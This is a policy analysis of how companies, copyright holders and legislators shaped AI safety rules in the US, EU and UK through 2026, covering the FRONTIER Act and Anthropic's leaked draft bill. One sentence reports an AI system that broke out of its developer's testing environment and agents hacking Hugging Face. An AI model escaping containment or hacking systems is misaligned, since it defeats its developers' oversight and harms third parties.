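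That policy came under pressure a year later, in July 2026, when the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models.

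The open-weight alliance reacted quickly. On July 24, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the other signatories published their letter. They asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and defended distillation, or training one model on another's output, as long as nobody extracted that output unlawfully. Three days later, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to argue that open models help defend against cyberattacks. The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and Adam Schiff. Warner called Huang's case compelling and doubted that open models were "a genie we can put back in the bottle."

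On August 4, officials told AI companies how the government would review new models before release. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, mostly those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American open-weight models are exempt, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. The details are uncertain because the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

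The exemption is backward on safety grounds. If the government misses a flaw in a closed model, the developer can still fix it, but a test before release is the last chance to catch one in an open model. Khawam (2026) makes a related point in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, that export controls can still help after developers lose control of their weights, but only if the government applies them in the right places.

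There are also practical arguments for exempting open models. American open models were generally less capable than the best closed ones, so the government may have wanted to start with the greatest dangers. A review would also delay American companies while Moonshot remained free to release its models. The first argument would no longer apply if an American company released an open model as capable as the best closed ones, but the exemption, as reported, would still cover that model.

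The July campaign was probably not decisive. The administration had been committed to open models for a year, and its AI adviser, David Sacks, had championed them in public. The companies were also not very divided by then. Google and OpenAI signed the letter within days, which left Anthropic as the only leading American developer known not to have signed. If Anthropic had signed too, the exemption would almost certainly have been the same. The letter may still have helped discourage the broader restrictions that some officials were considering.

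### Has the alliance held?

The members' products have changed a lot since 2024. In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." A week later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss. Meta and OpenAI now both release some weights and withhold others, although OpenAI's main business is still closed models.

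Meta resumed its support for open-weight models in August 2026. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Zuckerberg called for lower American barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. Meta released an open-weight model the same day. But when it launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights. In October, it released Muse Spark Open, which the name of an image file in the announcement suggests is based on version 1.2. If so, Meta may be keeping its newest models closed and opening older ones, which would let it support open weights without giving its best work to competitors.

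OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. The headline of *Jensen Huang backs open-weight AI* (Hsiao, 2026) refers to a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying for tighter controls, yet OpenAI signed the letter that same weekend. Both could be true, because the letter does not commit anyone to publish weights and leaves room for narrower rules on distillation, which OpenAI has an interest in restricting.

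Companies did not divide neatly between closed developers and everyone else, even before Google and OpenAI signed. Tom's Hardware wrote that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but Microsoft, for instance, sells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud service.

The alliance has therefore grown and held together, but mostly around the minimal demand that governments not ban open weights. On December 1, Huang argued for open models in a private session with members of the House of Representatives, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* (2026). The next day, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported a similar appeal from the Business Software Alliance, which stressed lower costs for companies in many industries.

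Chinese models are the most likely cause of a future split among defenders of open-weight models. A ban on them would help Meta and other American developers of open models by removing their strongest competitors. It would hurt start-ups that build on cheap Chinese models, and it could hurt Nvidia if those start-ups then bought less computing power. The White House has already separated the two groups, since its exemption covers only models made by American companies. The July letter does not mention China, perhaps because the signatories could not have agreed on what to say.

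## How have copyright disputes affected AI safety rules?

The AI Act exempts open-source developers from some of its documentation requirements, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Writers, publishers and musicians campaigned for rules like these. Copyright holders and performers have since joined several disputes over AI safety laws, usually on the same side as safety advocates, though often for different reasons.

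### Who is on each side?

Developers copy enormous numbers of books, articles, songs and pictures to train their models, and countries differ on whether this requires permission. American developers rely on fair use, an exception that courts apply case by case. EU law lets companies copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. British law has an exception, but only for non-commercial research.

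The largest developers, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, depend on these exceptions because nobody could negotiate a license for every page on the web. They also buy some licenses, especially for news. A few smaller developers barely need the exceptions. Bria, an Israeli company, trains image models on licensed pictures, and France's Pleias uses text that is out of copyright or free to reuse. Under Kennard's model of lobbying, strict copyright rules could benefit both companies because the rules would cost their competitors far more.

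Many copyright holders will accept AI training if they are paid for it. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. Universal Music sued the AI music company Udio in 2024, then settled and agreed to develop a licensed service with it. For such companies, a law that makes developers disclose their training data is partly a bargaining tool, since a publisher can't charge for copying it doesn't know about. Publishers also lose sales to middlemen. *UK news industry backs law to stop deceptive AI scraping* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a "$1bn" content market that depends on bots disguising their identity. British news publishers want a law against such bots, following a similar proposal in New York.

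The alliance with safety advocates is awkward because Anthropic has supported more state safety bills than its rivals have, but has also been a leading defendant in copyright suits. In June 2025, a judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to keep a library of pirated ones. That September, it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion.

### Why did the AI Act's copyright duties survive?

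In the spring of 2023, some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban training AI on copyrighted works. They settled for a disclosure rule in the Parliament's June text, which required developers of generative models to publish a summary of the copyrighted material they had trained on. Groups representing European writers, performers and press publishers lobbied to keep this rule. They had an ally in Axel Voss, a German member who had steered the EU's 2019 copyright directive through the Parliament.

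Copyright holders seem to have had some influence on the final text. Negotiators dropped the audits Spain had proposed in November 2023 but kept a copyright duty. Corporate Europe Observatory points out that the negotiators also deleted most of the Parliament's other duties for ordinary models, such as checks on fundamental rights, and left little except transparency rules.

Copyright holders could appeal to national interest too, since France has large publishing, film and music industries as well as Mistral. Governments also found the copyright duties easier to accept than audits, because the duties mostly required developers to plan how to comply with existing law.

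The Act's final text also lets developers keep the summary fairly general to protect trade secrets. Arthur Mensch of Mistral had said that the Act should not force him to disclose business secrets. Under the Commission's 2025 template, a developer names its main datasets and lists the 10 percent of scraped web domains from which it took the most content. That list would probably include a national newspaper's site but not a novelist's small website.

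Legislators applied both duties to open-source models because publishing a model's weights reveals very little about its training data. People who examine the weights can't reliably work out which books the model was trained on. The Act's preamble also extends the copyright policy to models trained outside Europe, so an American company that relies on fair use at home is supposed to respect European opt-outs if it sells the model in the EU.

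The copyright rules don't make a model less dangerous, since a developer could publish a perfect summary of the data used to train a model that helps people build weapons. But they gave copyright holders a good reason to oppose France, Germany and Italy's plan for self-regulation, which would have left those rules without legal force. Copyright holders helped defend binding rules for foundation models, but they were probably not decisive, because the Parliament's unity and the threshold that spared European start-ups are enough to explain why the binding rules survived.

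### Which companies signed the Code of Practice?

The Act describes developers' duties only in broad terms, so 13 independent experts drew up a voluntary code that explains how to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the code's three chapters. Those on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and the one on safety and security is for the few whose models pose systemic risk. Companies that accept the copyright chapter promise, among other things, to obey websites' instructions to scrapers, to avoid known piracy sites and not to bypass paywalls.

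*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they comply.

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Bria, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Pleias. Google accepted the copyright chapter despite warning that the rules might depart from existing EU copyright law. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January, according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki.

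Meta refused to sign any of the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act," according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Authors were also suing Meta over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which gave it a more specific reason to dislike the copyright chapter.

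Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said it "supports AI safety" but called the code's copyright provisions an overreach, in a statement quoted in The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. Neither company had changed its position by September 2026.

xAI's choice is unusually clear evidence that copyright rules can cost a safety measure support. If the code had been a single document, xAI would have had to accept copyright commitments it disliked or reject the safety ones along with them. Meta's refusal is harder to blame on copyright, because it could have signed the safety chapter alone, as xAI did. But the practical loss from either refusal is limited, since the Act's safety duties are binding on both companies anyway.

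### Did Hollywood support SB 1047 because of catastrophic risk?

In September 2024, the American actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047, according to *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024). About 125 entertainers then sent him their own letter. According to GovTech, they included the director J.J. Abrams, the producer Shonda Rhimes and the actors Jane Fonda, Mark Hamill and Pedro Pascal. The signers argued that grave threats from AI were no longer science fiction and that many of the industry's engineers took them seriously.

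A week earlier, Newsom had signed two laws protecting performers against unauthorized digital copies of themselves. The entertainers told him that SB 1047 was "not about protecting artists" but about protecting everyone, according to Deadline. Joely Fisher, the union's secretary-treasurer, told The Verge that its members also cared about the safe development of AI.

Dean Ball, who later proposed the private certification scheme described above, didn't believe it. In a passage quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the actors knew little about catastrophic risk, that some dismissed it entirely, and that they liked anything that "hurts AI." He also noted that Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had recruited more than 100 of the actors. The blog, which supported SB 1047, partly agreed. It said the union's first letter was mostly about copied voices and lost jobs, but that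 the later one showed more specific interest in existential risk. It also pointed to individual exceptions such as Joseph Gordon-Levitt, a longtime effective altruist (a member of a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety).

Ball was probably right that many signers had not studied the risks, but the same is true of most people who sign open letters. His claim of general hostility to AI is less convincing for SAG-AFTRA, which by then had made agreements with AI voice companies that let members license copies of their voices. A union that simply wanted to hurt the industry would be unlikely to make such agreements.

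But the union and its allies had their own priorities. A joint letter published by the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA, 2024) asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 together with AB 2013, a bill requiring developers to publish information about their training data. In 2025, SAG-AFTRA sponsored another California bill, AB 412, that would reveal which copyrighted works developers had used (SAG-AFTRA, 2025).

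Newsom signed AB 2013 on September 28 and vetoed SB 1047 the next day. Astral Codex Ten suggested that he signed several less important AI bills to make up for the veto. If so, the performers' other demands may have made it easier for him to reject SB 1047, because he could meet several of them without it. There is no sign that the performers' support brought SB 1047 closer to becoming law.

### How did the moratorium on state AI laws fail?

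Copyright holders and performers had more success in Congress in 2025. In May, Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill, which the House of Representatives passed by one vote. They planned to pass the bill in the Senate with a simple majority, under budget rules that required everything in it to affect federal spending or revenue. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the ban's main advocate, therefore tied the ban to federal money. By the end of June, it applied only to states that wanted part of a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Divided evenly, the fund would have given each state $10 million, a trivial sum for California to give up to keep its laws. But opponents feared that the wording would also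 put much larger broadband grants at risk.

Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation argued that companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules and that the United States would fall behind China. Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation* names OpenAI's Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen as supporters, and IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* names the trade association TechNet. Anthropic disagreed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in The New York Times in June that the ban was too blunt, and asked for a federal transparency standard instead.

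Opposition outside the industry was much broader. Arkansas Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, Trump's former press secretary, organized Republican governors against the moratorium. Seventeen of them and 37 state attorneys general spoke out, according to *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn. Parents and child-safety groups also opposed it. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote that the moratorium would let AI companies sell dangerous products "with impunity," according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

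The music industry's interest centered on Tennessee's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that restricts the use of AI to imitate an artist's voice without permission. The country music industry had championed it, according to WPLN, Nashville's public radio station. It is not a copyright law, since copyright protects a recording but not the sound of the singer's voice. But the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of performers, songwriters, publishers and others, also objected that the moratorium would stop states from making developers disclose whose work they had trained on.

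Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, spent the last weekend of June negotiating with Cruz. Their compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and let states regulate child safety online and the imitation of artists' voices. But according to Insurance Journal (2025), such state laws could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition could have undermined the exemptions, because an AI music company might have argued in court that checking every song for imitations of Tennessee's singers was a disproportionate burden.

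Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday, June 30, about a day after agreeing to it. She said it could let technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives," according to MeriTalk's *Senate overwhelmingly strikes AI regulation moratorium from bill*. That evening, she joined Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and Republican Susan Collins in backing an amendment to remove the moratorium entirely, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate adopted it by 99 votes to 1 early the next morning. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* notes that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

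Opposition to the moratorium was much narrower than the vote margin. Even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium once it was clearly going to fail, and he said that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it. He had a reason to blame her, but he may have been right. The 47 senators in the Democratic caucus needed four Republican votes to remove the moratorium. Collins, Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had criticized it, so Blackburn could have been the fourth.

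The music industry probably helped make Blackburn an opponent of the moratorium. She represented Tennessee, theTV and recording home of country music, and announced a campaign for governor five weeks later, so she had good reason to listen to musicians. But she also said that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law, neither of which deals with copyright. She found Cruz's offer inadequate even though it covered artists as well as children. Governors and child-safety groups made it easy for other Republicans to join her. Disputes over training data played a smaller part, and Anthropic's opposition probably mattered even less.

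The vote still mattered for AI safety laws. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act weeks before the vote, and Senator Wiener added disclosure requirements to SB 53 eight days after it. Even the five-year version would have penalized states for enforcing laws like these.

American copyright holders have since challenged the use of their works in AI training mainly through the courts. In March 2026, the White House told Congress that it considered training on copyrighted works lawful but wanted judges to settle the matter. Disclosure rules are also in dispute. xAI, which had rejected the EU's copyright chapter, sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025.

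### Did copyright delay a British safety law?

In Britain, a copyright dispute may have held back safety rules. The governing Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models. That December, the government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists the main alternatives as requiring licenses in all cases or allowing training with no opt-out. More than 10,000 people responded, and only 3 percent supported the opt-out plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026).

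Opponents tried to amend a bill about access to data that was already before Parliament. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords, led a campaign to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords kept adding versions of this duty to the bill, and the House of Commons kept removing them. The Lords gave way in June 2025. In return, the government agreed to publish a report and an economic assessment by March 18, 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026). The final law didn't include the protections that copyright holders had wanted, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI and copyright*.

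The dispute also affected plans for a separate AI safety bill. Ministers had first intended to write a short bill about the most advanced models. While the data bill was stuck, they reportedly decided to wait and write a broader one that also covered copyright. This made the safety rules depend on a copyright question the government couldn't answer. By March 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option" on copyright.

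PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials no longer expected an AI bill that spring and linked the delay to pressure from creative workers and media companies. None of the 37 bills the government announced on May 13 would regulate AI or settle the copyright question, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026).

The copyright dispute was one cause of the delay, but the government also wanted to attract American AI companies and avoid a conflict with the Trump administration. *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) noted that Prime Minister Keir Starmer was then facing the hardest political test of his career. Ministers might well have postponed a narrow safety bill anyway, but the copyright dispute made the delay easier to justify.

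By September, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer, and more than 70 members of Parliament asked him to support a ban on developing superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government declined (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then used copyright as an argument against new safety legislation. He said that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*).

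This is a poor argument. John Buyers, a lawyer interviewed by Breese, said the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed works risks a lawsuit from their owners, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime. It can avoid the problem by buying licenses or by training the model in another country. The photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim that Stability AI had illegally trained an image model on its pictures because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. A model trained only on licensed works can also be just as dangerous as one trained on unlicensed works.

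Ministers made more progress on safety when they left copyright out. On October 19, the government proposed adding powers over AI security incidents to an existing cybersecurity bill, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, criticized how much discretion these powers would give the government to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world.

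Copyright holders are still waiting for the government to act. Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, called for a legal duty to disclose training data, but in August the government promised only to look at best practice. In October, the chair of the committee on culture and media had to ask in a letter which minister was responsible for the issue, and when a consultation on digital copies of performers, due that summer, would begin (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

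### Do copyright holders protect safety provisions?

Copyright holders and performers have mostly protected whole laws that contain safety provisions, or the power to pass such laws, rather than specific provisions. Their campaigns don't seem to have saved any particular requirement for audits or incident reports, or any particular limit on releasing models. Nor can they reliably protect a whole law when politicians can satisfy artists separately, as Newsom did in 2024.

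The failed compromise in the US Senate shows how far the music industry's interests can diverge from those of safety advocates. It would have exempted state laws on artists' voices and children's safety, but not frontier safety laws such as the RAISE Act. If its drafters had left out the "undue or disproportionate burden" test, the music industry might have had little reason to keep fighting it. A future bill could offer artists firmer guarantees, and safety advocates would then have to defend state safety laws without artists' support.

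## Do the companies also divide over federal law?

Most AI companies still wanted a federal law after the Senate removed the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. A developer sells the same model in every state, so even companies that oppose each other over bills in Illinois or Massachusetts can agree that one national rule would be easier to follow than several state ones. They disagree about how much Congress should require of them in return for overriding state laws.

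### What the companies agree on

OpenAI, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the trade associations have all complained about a patchwork of state laws. Even Anthropic would have preferred a federal law to SB 53.

But this agreement can hide a large difference in what companies mean by "one federal standard." If Congress overrode the California, New York and Illinois laws and put nothing in their place, frontier developers would no longer have to undergo audits or report incidents. If Congress instead required an Illinois-style audit nationwide, the same developers would avoid only some duplicate paperwork.

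In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic said Congress should not preempt state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as a framework the company published at the same time. That condition was less demanding than it sounds, because Anthropic had written the framework itself. The company also wanted preemption to be "surgical," so that states could still regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

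The framework went well beyond disclosure. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Dario Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Axios also expected renewed accusations that Anthropic was proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance.

### The executive order of December 2025

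The moratorium's supporters tried again within months. In late 2025, Republican leaders in the House sought to add a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill but could not find enough support. President Trump signed an executive order on December 11 instead.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked indirectly. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband money, much as they could have under Senator Ted Cruz's version of the moratorium. The order also directed the president's advisers to draft a bill that would override state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

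The order didn't stop the largest states from legislating. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois went further the following July. Some legislators elsewhere may have dropped or softened bills for fear of a lawsuit, though that would be hard to detect. But companies that wanted to get rid of the state laws still had good reason to turn to Congress, because a lawsuit can take years and may fail.

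### What would the FRONTIER Act require?

The most detailed federal proposal came from two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan. On June 4, 2026, they published a draft of a much broader bill and invited comments (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They argued that policy for such a powerful technology would last only if both parties wrote it (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed it.

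On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes one of the added sponsors, Erin Houchin, on an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. She was apparently referring to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face.

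The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents within 72 hours. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor to check its compliance every year. To count as large, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years.

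Much of the FRONTIER Act's audit section closely resembles the Illinois law, including the rules that let developers forbid note-taking. But the two would cover slightly different companies. A developer with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $800 million on AI over three years would need an audit under the Illinois law but not under the federal bill. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the same three years would need one only under the federal bill.

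The federal penalties could be much higher. If a large developer skipped a test promised in its framework and took 30 days to correct this, the maximum penalty for a first violation in Illinois would be $1 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day counts as a separate violation, so the maximum would be $30 million.

The top tier is for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization," an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department, which would report on them at least every six months. The evaluator would judge whether the framework and the company's other precautions were good enough, whereas an Illinois auditor only checks whether the company kept its promises. The evaluation would also cover models the company used internally but had not released.

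The bill's standard for acceptable catastrophic risk is fairly permissive. A developer meets it if the model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Suppose a model would probably bring $300 billion in benefits but had a 1 percent chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so a simple comparison would favor releasing the model, although many people would find a 1 percent chance of such a disaster intolerable.

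In exchange, companies would get what the sponsors call a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk. The bill would override the main parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws. State attorneys general could still sue developers, but they would be enforcing the federal rules.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI regulation, gave the bill a mixed reception in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). One of the bill's sponsors, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" and only a first step.

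### The Senate talks

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the day its sponsors introduced it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending there in September. By then, Republicans and Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee were negotiating a different bill that seemed to have better prospects. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, called it the bill most likely to lead to action that year.

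Cruz chairs that committee, and its senior Democrat is Maria Cantwell, who had helped defeat his moratorium. On September 9, Cantwell publicly raised concerns about the talks. OpenAI supported the talks more than any other company did, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were skeptical and said the talks risked letting the industry police itself.

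The two companies had therefore divided much as they had in Massachusetts. OpenAI had a reasonable case for the Senate bill if nothing stronger could pass. But a weak federal law that preempted the states could leave the public less protected than no federal law would, because it might eliminate the Illinois audit without replacing it with anything comparable.

The disagreement among companies was only one obstacle to a federal law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in mid-September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, despite increasingly urgent warnings from the industry. By early December, Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act or any other law on frontier AI safety. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

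### Anthropic's leaked draft

On October 16, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) and other reports focused on the bill's high bar for blocking a model. The government could block one only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale set in California's SB 53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). The FRONTIER Act uses the same scale, but its provisions on blocking differ in almost every other respect.

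| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | The Commerce Department licenses them and must find them independent of the industry | They register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | The Commerce Department asks a federal court for an order |
| State laws | Overrides state laws on frontier AI but leaves others, such as child safety laws | Much the same, but also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |
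| Later rules | The Commerce Department sets minimum standards for frameworks and evaluations and can update them | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

Under both bills, as in Illinois, developers choose their own evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, argued that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome checks. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes him and several other critics.

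The FRONTIER Act includes two measures meant to prevent this. An evaluator must submit its methods for approval before it gets a license, and it can lose the license if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected. The threat of losing a license has to be the main deterrent, because the bill makes licensed evaluators almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe.

The difference over later rules may be just as important. A rule written in 2026 could soon be out of date, and with state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen it. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, told Hashim that a law preempting state safety laws should at least be able to evolve. The FRONTIER Act is more flexible, but the Commerce Department could only raise its thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous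 models with less computing power, the department could not extend the law to those models.

### Would the draft have made it harder to block a model?

Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups behind SB 1047, said the draft made him "viscerally angry." He argued that it would probably make it even harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model.

The charge is most convincing about the states. A state attorney general can already sue a developer under older laws, as Rob Bonta did when he sued OpenAI in November. Anthropic's draft would have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could have gone to a federal court, but it would have needed to prove its case from scratch, since the judge could not defer to the department or to the evaluators. The judge would also have had to consider how an order might harm the developer,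 its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

It is less clear whether the federal government would have lost power. In June 2026, it had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two best models, without asking a judge first. Anthropic says its draft would not have replaced export controls or other national security powers. But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. If the government could still have used export controls this way, the draft would have given it an additional way to block models. If not, the draft would have taken away the only method the government had used.

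The two bills would also have worked at different speeds. An evaluator might conclude on Monday that a model due for release on Friday could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours of that conclusion, and an emergency order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that under Anthropic's draft, the 72 hours would have started only when the evaluator finished the whole assessment. The Commerce Department would then have had to persuade a judge.

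That could still have been fairly quick. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who had defended SB 1047 as thezvi, acknowledged that the department could have obtained a temporary restraining order without warning the developer. But Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the government should be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court afterward, because some AI disasters might be irreversible.

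Hashim was harsh about Anthropic's draft overall, but he thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on companies' security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic has direct experience of these problems, so it is not surprising that it covered them better than two congressional offices did.

### How did Anthropic respond?

Anthropic first defended the bill. A spokesperson told Politico that it represented the company's June framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on." A few days later, the company was "on the defensive," according to *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026).

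Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, then published a longer reply, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. He said the draft only translated the framework into legal language for a few interested offices and left out newer ideas the company was still working on.

Cimino conceded the most on preemption. He said Anthropic would rewrite that part to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down its models. But he said some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation, so supporters of a law would need to offer something on preemption. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds for harm. On blocking, he defended courts as a safeguard against abuse but agreed that the standard of proof should not be so high that the government could never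 meet it.

Amodei went further on December 7, in a reply to a critic on X. *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, translates the reply in full. He took responsibility for two mistakes, presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and making its preemption clause too broad. He also said he had not read the draft, because Anthropic had not meant it as a serious attempt to pass a law. That is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement in October that Congress should act on it.

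Amodei's main argument for using courts was that a rule that sounds strict may be lenient in practice. An agency that can block any model without explaining itself may become careless about what it approves, while having to convince a judge would force it to study each case properly. This is a reasonable concern about unlimited power, but the FRONTIER Act limits the Commerce Secretary's power. A final order must include a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. Every order must also state what would lead the government to lift it, and it can be set aside later. The bill therefore requires much of the discipline Amodei wants without making the government wait for a judge.

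Amodei also conceded much more than Cimino. He said federal rules should mainly be a floor, which would leave states free to add stricter ones. He promised Anthropic's support for mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a waiting period to slow down AI systems that improve themselves, and a power to block unsafe releases.

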